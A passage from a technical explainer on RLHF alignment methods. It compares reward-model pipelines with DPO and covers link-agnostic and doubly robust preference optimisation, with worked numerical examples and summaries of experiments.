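In practice, the policy model is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. The reward model scores a finished response, while the policy model generates each token before the rest of the response exists, so its probabilities must reflect how well the response is likely to turn out.

Let $q^*(y_t)$ be the value of choosing token $y_t$, given the text so far. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta}$ and rescales. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the finished response. For any earlier token,

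$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\Big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\Big],$$

where $s$ is the next token. This is a kind of average over everything the reference policy might write next, with extra weight on continuations that have high rewards.

Suppose a response has two tokens and $\beta=1$. If the first token is $a$, the reference policy is equally likely to complete the response with a reward of 0 or a reward of 2. If the first token is $b$, every completion has a reward of 1. The values are 1.43 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so a policy that starts from equal probabilities should choose $a$ 61% of the time. Now suppose the reference policy produces the completion with a reward of 2 only 10% of the time after $a$. The value of $a$ falls to 0.49, and the policy should choose it only 38% of the time, even though the reward model's targets are the same because the reward of each response hasn't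 changed.

Swamy and colleagues make the same point with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A policy and its values $q^*$ are easy to convert into each other with an exponential or a logarithm, but finding either from the reward requires planning ahead. DPO fits a policy directly to the comparisons, so it has to learn the results of that planning from human choices.

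This may explain why a small reward model is often good enough. Shi and colleagues note that Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

### A sparse reward and a dense policy

The harder target can also require more data, even when both models can represent the truth. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with the reward

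$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,\eta^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,\psi_1(a,b),\qquad \psi(a,b)=\psi(b)+\big(\zeta^\top\psi(a)\big)e_1.$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of $d$ features, $\psi_1$ is the first feature, and $e_1$ is the vector $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The weights $\eta$ are *sparse*, meaning only $k$ of the $d$ entries are non-zero. The vector $\zeta$ describes how the first token affects the value of the second, and all its entries can be non-zero.

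For the first token, a reward model needs to learn only $\eta$, but the policy must also account for what follows. If the reference policy's choice of second token doesn't depend on the first, the value of what follows is $\zeta^\top\psi(a)$ plus a constant. The policy's weights for the first token are therefore $\eta+\zeta$, which are generally not sparse.

The proof relies on four main assumptions:

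- The weights for the second token are known.
- Every response in the data repeats one token, so people compare $aa$ with $bb$.
- The compared pairs vary by a similar amount in every feature direction.
- The features and weights have bounded length.

The table gives the mean squared error in the estimated reward gaps on the compared pairs. The last column shows orders of magnitude, without constants, for $d=1000$, $k=10$ and a million comparisons.

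| Estimator | Order of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at most $k$ non-zero weights | $k\log d/n$ | 0.00007 |
| Reward model, penalty on the sum of absolute weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.008 |
| Direct method, maximum likelihood | $d/n$ | 0.001 |

The first estimator needs about one-fourteenth as many comparisons as the direct method for the same error, but it requires knowing $k$, and an exhaustive search would have to check more than $10^{23}$ sets of ten features. The second estimator is practical to compute, but its guarantee is better than $d/n$ only below about 14,500 comparisons. The proof that the direct method can't beat $d/n$ applies only from about $d^2$, or a million, comparisons. The theorem therefore establishes a gap with the direct method only for the first estimator, which is hard to compute.

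The advantage also shrinks if more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2 to 7.5% of the weights are enough for an effective reward model with fixed features. At 5%, the factor of 14 in the example falls to about 3.

A similar result for regret holds only for a limited range of sample sizes. The pipeline's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dk\log d/n}$, while the direct method's is at least of order $d^2/n$ in the worst case. In the example, the direct method's lower bound exceeds the pipeline's upper bound only between about one million and 14 million comparisons. The proof also relies on a vocabulary and a reference policy chosen to expose the errors in a particular estimate.

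The direct method has all the information it needs in this task. The features and the reference policy are known, so one could compute $\zeta$, subtract it from the policy's weights and look for a sparse remainder. Standard DPO instead searches all the policies in its class, while the pipeline searches only those that are optimal for a sparse reward.

### How two stages can help without adding information

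Swamy and colleagues propose that the same thing happens in real language models. They begin with the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. It implies that nothing computed from the comparisons, including a reward model and its labels for new responses, can contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do.

Learning a reward first and then a policy can still make better use of limited data if training tends to find simple rewards first. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward from a restricted set, then finding its best policy, gives the same policy as DPO restricted to policies that are optimal for rewards in that set. This requires the policy class to contain that best policy and the reward set to contain the reward implied by the restricted DPO solution. Nobody knows a practical way to impose the restriction on DPO directly,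 but learning the reward first imposes it automatically.

Their Pythia experiments on Reddit summaries, run with three random seeds, support several parts of this explanation, but they test the pipeline, not online DPO with fresh human judgements.

Reward models predicted held-out human choices more accurately than policies whose log-probabilities were used as the reward, although both started from the same network and trained on the same data. Measuring the log-probability relative to the reference policy, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. The three methods ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that a model can judge summaries without the policy's full capacity.

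Swamy and colleagues tested other explanations. After one pass of DPO, a round of training with the reward model improved the policy more than a second pass over the human comparisons did, so the benefit wasn't just from extra training. The improvement also appeared when they measured the penalised fit to the data directly, without GPT-4o as the judge. To test whether reward models benefit more from varied data, they used only summaries from the starting model, labelled by GPT-4o. The reward model still improved on DPO.

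If the benefit exists because judging is easier than writing, it should disappear when the two are equally hard. Besides the two-word summaries described earlier, Swamy and colleagues tested this with a reward based on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the same order in the model's summary. To score a summary this way, a model must have learned what the reference summary says, and it could then copy that summary. The extra round with a reward model brought no improvement. A second pass of DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

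These results fit the explanation well, but the researchers didn't measure how simple the learned rewards were. They describe the hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

### What small models can show

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward, and compared the pipeline with online DPO over three random seeds.

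The experiments limited the policy by freezing the first half of the network's layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. In the cases with a good reward model, the pipeline used the true reward, so there was no error from learning a reward model.

| Reward model | Policy model | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Fully trained | Pipeline, by more as the rewards were scaled up |
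| True reward | Half frozen | Pipeline |
| Limited | Fully trained | Online DPO |
| Limited | Half frozen | Online DPO |

The second and third rows match the theory. The first row fits a separate prediction that large rewards make online DPO's gradient a worse approximation to the gradient of the penalised objective. The theory is consistent with either result in the last row, and Shi and colleagues attribute the pipeline's worse performance there to an especially weak reward model.

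In another test, they trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled either for overall quality or for safety. The reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implied rewards when data was scarce. This is consistent with the idea that a reward is easier to learn than a policy, but it doesn't test whether sparsity is the reason.

Experiments of this size can show that each kind of failure occurs in a real neural network, but not which case applies to a much larger model, because the researchers created the limits by freezing layers. Shi and colleagues cite larger studies for support, but those results can be interpreted in other ways. The researchers suggest that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review test because the reward model was weak, yet DPO also beat PPO when PPO trained on the true reward.

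More data could help distinguish the explanations. If the policy model is too limited, the pipeline's advantage should remain however many comparisons people provide, but if the reward is just easier to learn, the advantage should eventually disappear. The roughly constant advantage in Swamy and colleagues' experiments is compatible with a limited policy model, but also with a dataset too small for the advantage to start shrinking.

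## Can the policy be estimated without trusting the assumed model of choice?

If people share one set of rewards but the link function is unknown, comparisons can still determine the best policy, as long as they are varied enough and the developer fixes in advance how far the policy may move from the reference policy. If people's choices don't follow any reward, a developer can estimate how often people would prefer the new policy's responses to the old one's.

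### How a wrong link misleads both routes

Suppose labellers favour whichever response they read first, as though it had 3 extra points of reward. The order is random and nobody records it. The link function in the data is then an average of two logistic curves:

$$\Phi(u)=\tfrac12\sigma(u-3)+\tfrac12\sigma(u+3).$$

Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 5. An unlimited number of people compare A with B, B with D, and A with C, and the better response wins 63%, 75% and 87% of the time, respectively. Bradley-Terry converts these frequencies into reward gaps of 0.54, 1.09 and 1.86. It therefore places D 0.54 + 1.09 = 1.63 above A and C 1.86 above A, which ranks C over D even though D has the higher true reward.

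This error affects both the pipeline and DPO. The earlier proof that they agree requires only that choices depend on reward gaps, so it holds even if the assumed link is wrong. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, both give C 45% of the time and D 36% of the time, whereas the best policy gives C 26% of the time and D 70%.

If people also compared A with D, the log-odds in D's favour would be 2.76, far from 1.63, so no Bradley-Terry reward could fit all the pairs, however large the network. Wills and colleagues point out that this can happen even when preferences have a consistent order, as they do here. They also prove that, if the log-odds and the scores are bounded, the excess loss is at least proportional to the average squared sum of the log-odds around loops of three responses.

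Assuming the right link can reduce bias. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) simulates comparisons among 100 items and estimates each item's score with and without assuming a logistic link. The Bradley-Terry estimates, which assume one, usually had less bias when the noise matched the assumed logistic distribution. When it didn't, their bias in one item's score exceeded 0.16, while the estimator with an unknown link had almost none. One of the wrong links was logistic with a different spread, which only rescales the scores and so needn't affect the policy.

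### One number for each comparison

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, lets the link be any increasing function that turns a reward gap into a probability. The training objective has a budget $\kappa$ in place of the penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\le\kappa.$$

The solution $\pi^*$ has the usual exponential form, with the temperature $\beta^*$ at which its KL divergence from the reference policy equals the budget $\kappa$. The budget must be small enough to constrain the policy. In the first three-response example, always giving C has a KL divergence of 1.61 from the reference policy, so $\kappa$ must be below 1.61.

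For any policy $\pi$, define

$$h_\pi(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)},\qquad t_\pi=h_\pi(x,y_1)-h_\pi(x,y_2).$$

The first quantity is the implied reward at a temperature of 1, and the second is the *index* of a comparison. The true reward equals $\beta^*h_{\pi^*}$ plus a prompt-only term, which cancels in the gap, so

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\Phi(\beta^*t_{\pi^*})=\Psi(t_{\pi^*}).$$

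The choice depends on the prompt and the two responses only through the index $t_{\pi^*}$, and $\Psi$ is an unknown increasing function. Econometricians have studied such *single-index models* since the 1980s, usually to estimate a few coefficients. Kallus instead estimates the policy, which may be a neural network. If the policy class contains the best policy, some policy in the class and some increasing function together reproduce people's choices exactly. The argument extends to other divergences, with the derivative of the penalty replacing the logarithm.

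Since $\Psi$ absorbs $\beta^*$, the data no longer determine the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with the logistic link predict the same choices as rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with a link half as steep. The two sets lead to different policies at a fixed temperature of 1, but to the same policy under a fixed budget $\kappa$. If $\kappa=0.32$, the first set needs a temperature of 1 and the second a temperature of 2, and both give the policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The developer therefore chooses $\kappa$ instead of $\beta$.

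### Which comparisons identify the policy

An unknown link leaves a further ambiguity, because stretching the index unevenly also preserves the order of the choice probabilities. For example, two equally common prompts might each have two responses and a uniform reference policy. If people choose the better response 73% of the time for the first prompt and 88% for the second, the reward gap between the responses must be larger for the second prompt, but it could be 2 times as large or 8 times. With an average KL budget of 0.22, the resulting policy gives the better response 73% and 88% of the time if the gap is 2 times as large. If it is 8 times as large, those figures become 58% and 92%, because more of the budget goes to the second prompt.

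Comparisons with a third response can settle the question. Suppose that for some prompt, people prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, which are equal, so 88% must correspond to exactly twice the gap of 73%, whatever the link.

Kallus turns this into a general proof. Suppose another policy has an index $t$ that fits equally well, so $t_{\pi^*}=m(t)$ for some increasing function $m$. Gaps add up under both policies, which requires

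$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero, $m(u)=au$. The other policy's implied rewards therefore differ from the best policy's only in scale and in terms that depend on the prompt alone, and the budget removes the difference in scale.

The equation holds everywhere only if, for every candidate policy, every index value $u$ in its range and every small $v$, some prompt has three responses with successive gaps of $u$ and $v$, and people compare all three pairs. The example with A, B, C and D fails this condition. Its three frequencies show only that the A–B gap is smaller than the B–D gap, which is smaller than the A–C gap. They don't show whether the A–B and B–D gaps add up to more than the A–C gap, so without the logistic assumption, which gives a wrong answer here, we would have no answer.

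The link must also be the same for every prompt and pair. If people judge long responses less consistently than short ones, a single index no longer explains their choices. Kallus considers the weaker assumption that the better response in each pair wins more than half the time. The data then show which response is better but not by how much, so they identify the policy only for simple classes, such as those with a linear index. The standard estimator's error for linear indices falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

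### Three ways to fit the policy

For each candidate policy, the first method, PSPO, calculates the index of every comparison and finds the increasing link that makes the observed choices most likely. It then searches for the policy that, with its fitted link, gives those choices the highest likelihood.

A simple algorithm finds the best link exactly by sorting the comparisons by index and averaging neighbouring outcomes wherever they are out of order. Suppose that in five sorted comparisons the first response loses, wins, loses, wins and wins. The fitted probabilities are 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, and the likelihood is 1/4. A policy that sorts the same comparisons with both losses first gets a likelihood of 1. Small changes to a policy can change the order abruptly, which makes this objective hard to optimise. Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the best policy as the amount of data grows without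 limit, but does not give a rate of convergence.

**Estimating the link by regression.** The second method, OSPO, estimates how often the first response wins at a given index by taking a weighted average of outcomes from comparisons with similar indices. It then treats this estimate as the link in the likelihood.

Errors in the estimated link do little damage, because the expected log-likelihood is highest at the true probability and nearly flat around it. If the true probability is 50% and the regression gives 55%, the expected log-likelihood falls by only 0.005. An error twice as large costs four times as much. Kallus's bound reflects this. Leaving out constants and a term for the failure probability, the error in $h$, after removing scale and prompt-only terms, is at most

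$$(1+\Gamma)\,\varrho_n+\Gamma\zeta+\zeta^2.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest error in the estimated link over all candidate policies, and $\Gamma$ measures how quickly that error changes as the policy moves away from the best one. The rate $\varrho_n$ depends on the policy class. For a simple class with complexity $v$, it is $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$. For a richer class, in which the logarithm of the number of indices distinguishable at resolution $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p$ between 0 and 2, the rate is $n^{-1/(2+p)}$.

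The terms with $\zeta$ become negligible when the link is smooth enough and the regression is suitable, but with basic kernel regression and little smoothness they shrink only as $n^{-1/3}$ and can dominate. The regression also fits a policy's index and its negative equally well, and using the negative would favour the worst responses. A separate check of whether the index rises with people's choices determines the correct sign.

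The third method, RSPO, needs no link. It pairs a comparison that the first response won with one that it lost, and checks whether the policy gives the won comparison the higher index. Its objective is the share of these pairs that the policy orders correctly. As long as the true link is increasing, ranking by the true index gives the best possible order. Ranking comparisons against each other uses the size of each gap in implied reward as well as its sign, whereas checking only whether the chosen response has the higher implied reward would use just the sign.

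RSPO's guarantee has the same rate as OSPO's for simple classes but can be much worse for rich ones. At $p=2$, Kallus derives a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO.

These bounds also limit the error in the policy's probabilities once the policy meets the budget exactly. If rewards are bounded, they therefore limit the shortfall in expected reward on the same budget. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives each response either zero probability or at least some fixed minimum, which would be tiny for long texts. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy. If the class doesn't, each of the three methods converges to its own best fit, and Kallus gives no guarantee for any of them.

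### Testing the unknown link

In Kallus's first experiment the researcher controls everything. Each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers, there are ten possible responses, and the reference policy is uniform. A randomly chosen neural network defines the rewards, and the policies use the same architecture, so the class contains the best policy by design. The link is

$$\tfrac12\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big),$$

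where $s$ runs from 0, which is logistic, to 1.5. The change is drastic. At $s=0$, people choose a response that is better by 1 reward point 98% of the time. At $s=1.5$, they choose it 56% of the time.

Kallus trained each method on 1,000 comparisons and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Every policy had a KL budget of 0.2. With the logistic link, all the methods did well. As $s$ rose, DPO's average reward fell. PSPO stayed roughly level but did worse than OSPO, which was best at every value of $s$.

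RSPO also got worse, though it withstood small departures from the logistic link. The version in the experiment isn't link-free, because a step-shaped ranking objective has no useful gradient. Kallus replaces it with a logistic loss over pairs of comparisons:

$$\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big),$$

where $s_i$ is here the implied reward of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus that of the other, at a temperature of 1. This is DPO with two comparisons in each term, and the theorem for exact ranking doesn't cover it.

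The second experiment used the 0.6-billion-parameter language model Qwen3. The reference policy generated two responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and scores from a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true rewards. Kallus rescaled the reward gaps to a standard deviation of 1 and simulated choices with similar shifted links. At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO again did worse than the others as the link became less logistic. This time the logistic version of RSPO was the most stable alternative, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisier results.

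This experiment is weak evidence about real training. Each run made 25 policy updates of 16 comparisons each, or about 400 comparisons in total. Kallus repeated the runs four times and scored them on 64 prompts from the training set. He also mixed a 5% logistic component into the link for PSPO and OSPO to keep training stable. The experiment shows that the methods can run on a language model and that their advantage is in the expected direction, but it can't measure the advantage well.

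To meet the budget, the developer finishes by finding the right temperature on $m$ unlabeled prompts, and the error from this step falls roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. The adjusted policy is proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}^{1-1/\beta}\,\pi_\theta^{1/\beta}$, which is hard to sample from exactly when generating one token at a time. Kallus instead mixes the two models' scores for each next token. This ignores how the choice of a token affects the rest of the response, and it requires running two networks to write one answer.

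### When no reward fits

Methods that leave the link unknown still assume that everyone's choices reflect one set of rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses, in which people prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time, and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. No single set of rewards can produce this cycle with any increasing link.

The example divides the responses into two groups, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, with reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for $a$ to $d$. The log-odds between the groups, averaged under the reference policy, favour the first by 0.32, but the best Bradley-Terry reward gives the second an average advantage of about 0.07. The results differ because the near-unanimous choice of $b$ over $d$ dominates the average log-odds but has less influence on the fit. A simple count of wins agrees with the Bradley-Terry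 result, since responses from the second group beat a random response from the reference policy slightly more often than responses from the first group do. Without a shared reward, which group is better depends on what the developer averages.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, choose the count of wins. Let $g(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Their objective is the policy's *total preference*,

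$$p(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[g(x,y,y')\big],$$

or how often people would prefer its response to one from the reference policy. This is the Borda score with alternatives drawn from the reference policy, so it exists even when preferences form a cycle. If Bradley-Terry does hold and there is no penalty, the policy with the highest total preference also has the highest expected reward. With a penalty the two objectives usually give different policies, because a probability of winning levels off as the reward gap grows.

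### One correct component is enough

One way to estimate total preference is to fit a preference model $\hat g$ and average its predictions over the policy's responses, but this fails if the model is wrong. Another is to reweight the observed choices by the ratio $w(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)$, which fails if $\hat\pi_{\rm ref}$ isn't the policy that generated the responses in the dataset. That policy is often unknown because public datasets mix responses from several models.

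Xu and colleagues (2025) combine the two. For a comparison of $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $z=1$ if the person chose $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, the estimator averages

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big]}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\big[w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big]\big[z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big]}_{\text{correction}}.$$

If the preference model is correct, its errors $z-\hat g$ average zero for every pair, so the correction also averages zero, whatever the weights. If the weights are correct, the correction cancels the preference model's error on the new policy's responses, provided the model's probabilities for the two orderings of a pair add up to one.

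Suppose a prompt has two responses, people prefer the first 80% of the time, and the reference policy gives each half the time. A new policy that gives the first response 90% of the time has a total preference of 0.62. Let the wrong preference model predict 50% for every pair, and let the wrong reference policy give the first response 75% of the time. With unlimited data the estimates are:

| Preference model | Reference policy | Estimated total preference |
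|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.62 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.62 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.62 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.56 |

When both components are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Improving the preference model's prediction from 50% to 65% halves its error, which halves the bias from 0.06 to 0.03. Statisticians call such an estimator *doubly robust* and have long used estimators of this kind to measure the effects of medical treatments. If both components become accurate quickly enough, this estimator also reaches the lowest possible mean squared error in large samples.

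### Regret with two imperfect models

The training method, DRPO, maximises the estimated total preference minus a KL penalty. Let $e_g$ and $e_{\rm ref}$ be the typical errors of the preference model and the reference policy, and let $v$ measure the complexity of the policy class. If every policy's probability ratio to the reference policy is bounded, the learned policy's total preference falls short of the best in its class by at most order

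$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+e_g\,e_{\rm ref}.$$

This measure of regret leaves out the penalty, so a small $\beta$ is better. The bound doesn't assume Bradley-Terry. If Bradley-Terry does hold, Xu and colleagues (2025) can compare three methods by their shortfall in expected reward, again without the penalty. With $e_r$ for the error in the estimated reward and $c$ for a constant, the bounds are of order

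$$\underbrace{\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+e_r\,e_{\rm ref}}_{\text{DRPO}},\qquad\underbrace{\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+e_r}_{\text{pipeline with PPO}},\qquad\underbrace{e^{-c/\beta}+\frac1\beta\sqrt{\frac vn}+e_{\rm ref}}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01. The bounds are upper limits with unknown constants, so they don't prove DRPO does better on any given problem. Its advantage over DPO also depends on not knowing exactly which reference policy generated the responses. If the developer knows that policy exactly, $e_{\rm ref}$ is zero in both bounds.

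An experiment on film reviews tested the estimator itself. The quantity to estimate was the total preference of a small model trained with DPO, and its true value was 0.681. Across 500 simulations, the error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons when both components were wrong. It kept shrinking when one component was correct, and it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons when both were correct.

Xu and colleagues (2025) then trained policies on Reddit summaries and Anthropic-HH dialogues, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On summaries, DRPO clearly beat both DPO and PPO, using a reference policy that was probably wrong because its developers had trained it on different data. On dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model did about as well as DPO and beat PPO 57% of the time, although it used the same reward model as PPO. A more general preference model gave the best dialogue results.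 The researchers tuned PPO more carefully than DRPO, which strengthens the comparison, but they didn't test larger models.

DRPO's main weakness is that its weights can become enormous for long responses, as can the importance weights for reusing old comparisons. DRPO caps its weights, which brings back some bias, so its double robustness is most reliable for policies that stay close to the reference.

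### Less noise around the same answer

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the Bradley-Terry model and try to estimate its best fit more precisely. Their method, *variance-reduced preference optimization* (VRPO), adds a second, more flexible preference model $\hat g$ and requires the policy that wrote the responses to be known. The loss has three parts:

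1. The usual logistic loss on people's choices.
2. Minus the expected loss on the same pairs if $\hat g$ had made the choices.
3. Plus the expected loss on new pairs, written by the same policy for the same prompts, with $\hat g$ again making the choices.

The second and third parts cancel on average because the old and new pairs come from the same distribution. This holds even if $\hat g$ is poor, so the target is still the same Bradley-Terry fit.

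The method gains precision because the fit of a wrong model depends on which pairs people happen to compare, as in the earlier examples with limited models. The extra parts correct for this chance variation in the sampled pairs. If the model is right, the gain disappears in large samples. Ye and colleagues prove that when the model is wrong, the method lowers the variance of the reward and policy estimates, which improves the regret bound.

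The large-sample gain can be small. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and a single-feature reward model, a perfect $\hat g$ and unlimited new pairs would reduce the variance by about 2%, as much as collecting about 2% more comparisons would. In the example where A and B are equally good but the model must place C halfway between them, the reduction is 7%. This reduction would approach a third only if nobody ever preferred C.

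On Anthropic-HH, VRPO's responses beat DPO's 77 to 81% of the time. A variance reduction on the scale of these examples is unlikely to explain such a wide margin. The misfit may be much worse for real language models, or the new pairs may also help by giving the policy many more responses to train on.

### What each method still assumes

*Sign-SZPO* (2025), by Zhang and Ying, also allows an unknown link but covers tasks with many steps. It makes small changes to the policy and uses batches of comparisons between the resulting sequences to find which direction improves it. It doesn't have to recover the link because it needs only the direction, but it does need new comparisons as the policy changes.

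| Method | What choices must follow | What else it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO, OSPO and RSPO, Kallus | A shared reward and one increasing link | A policy class that contains the best policy, comparisons among three or more responses | Harder training, then adjusting the policy to the budget |
| *Sign-SZPO* | A shared reward and an increasing link | Batches of comparisons between sequences | New human judgements during training |
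| DRPO, Xu and colleagues (2025) | Any stable preference probabilities | A correct preference model or a correct reference policy | A preference model, sampling during training, unstable weights |
| VRPO, Ye and colleagues | Any stable preference probabilities, but it still aims at the Bradley-Terry fit | A known sampling policy, a good second preference model for the full gain | A second preference model and new responses |

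Repeated judgements of the same pairs can help a developer choose a method. If people share one reward and one increasing link, and most prefer C to B and B to A, then the majority for C over A must be at least as large as either of the others. If the data pass this test but fail the Bradley-Terry loop test, that suggests only the link is wrong. Failing both tests rules out Kallus's methods as well. Many preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so a developer can't run either test on them without a model to pool the pairs.
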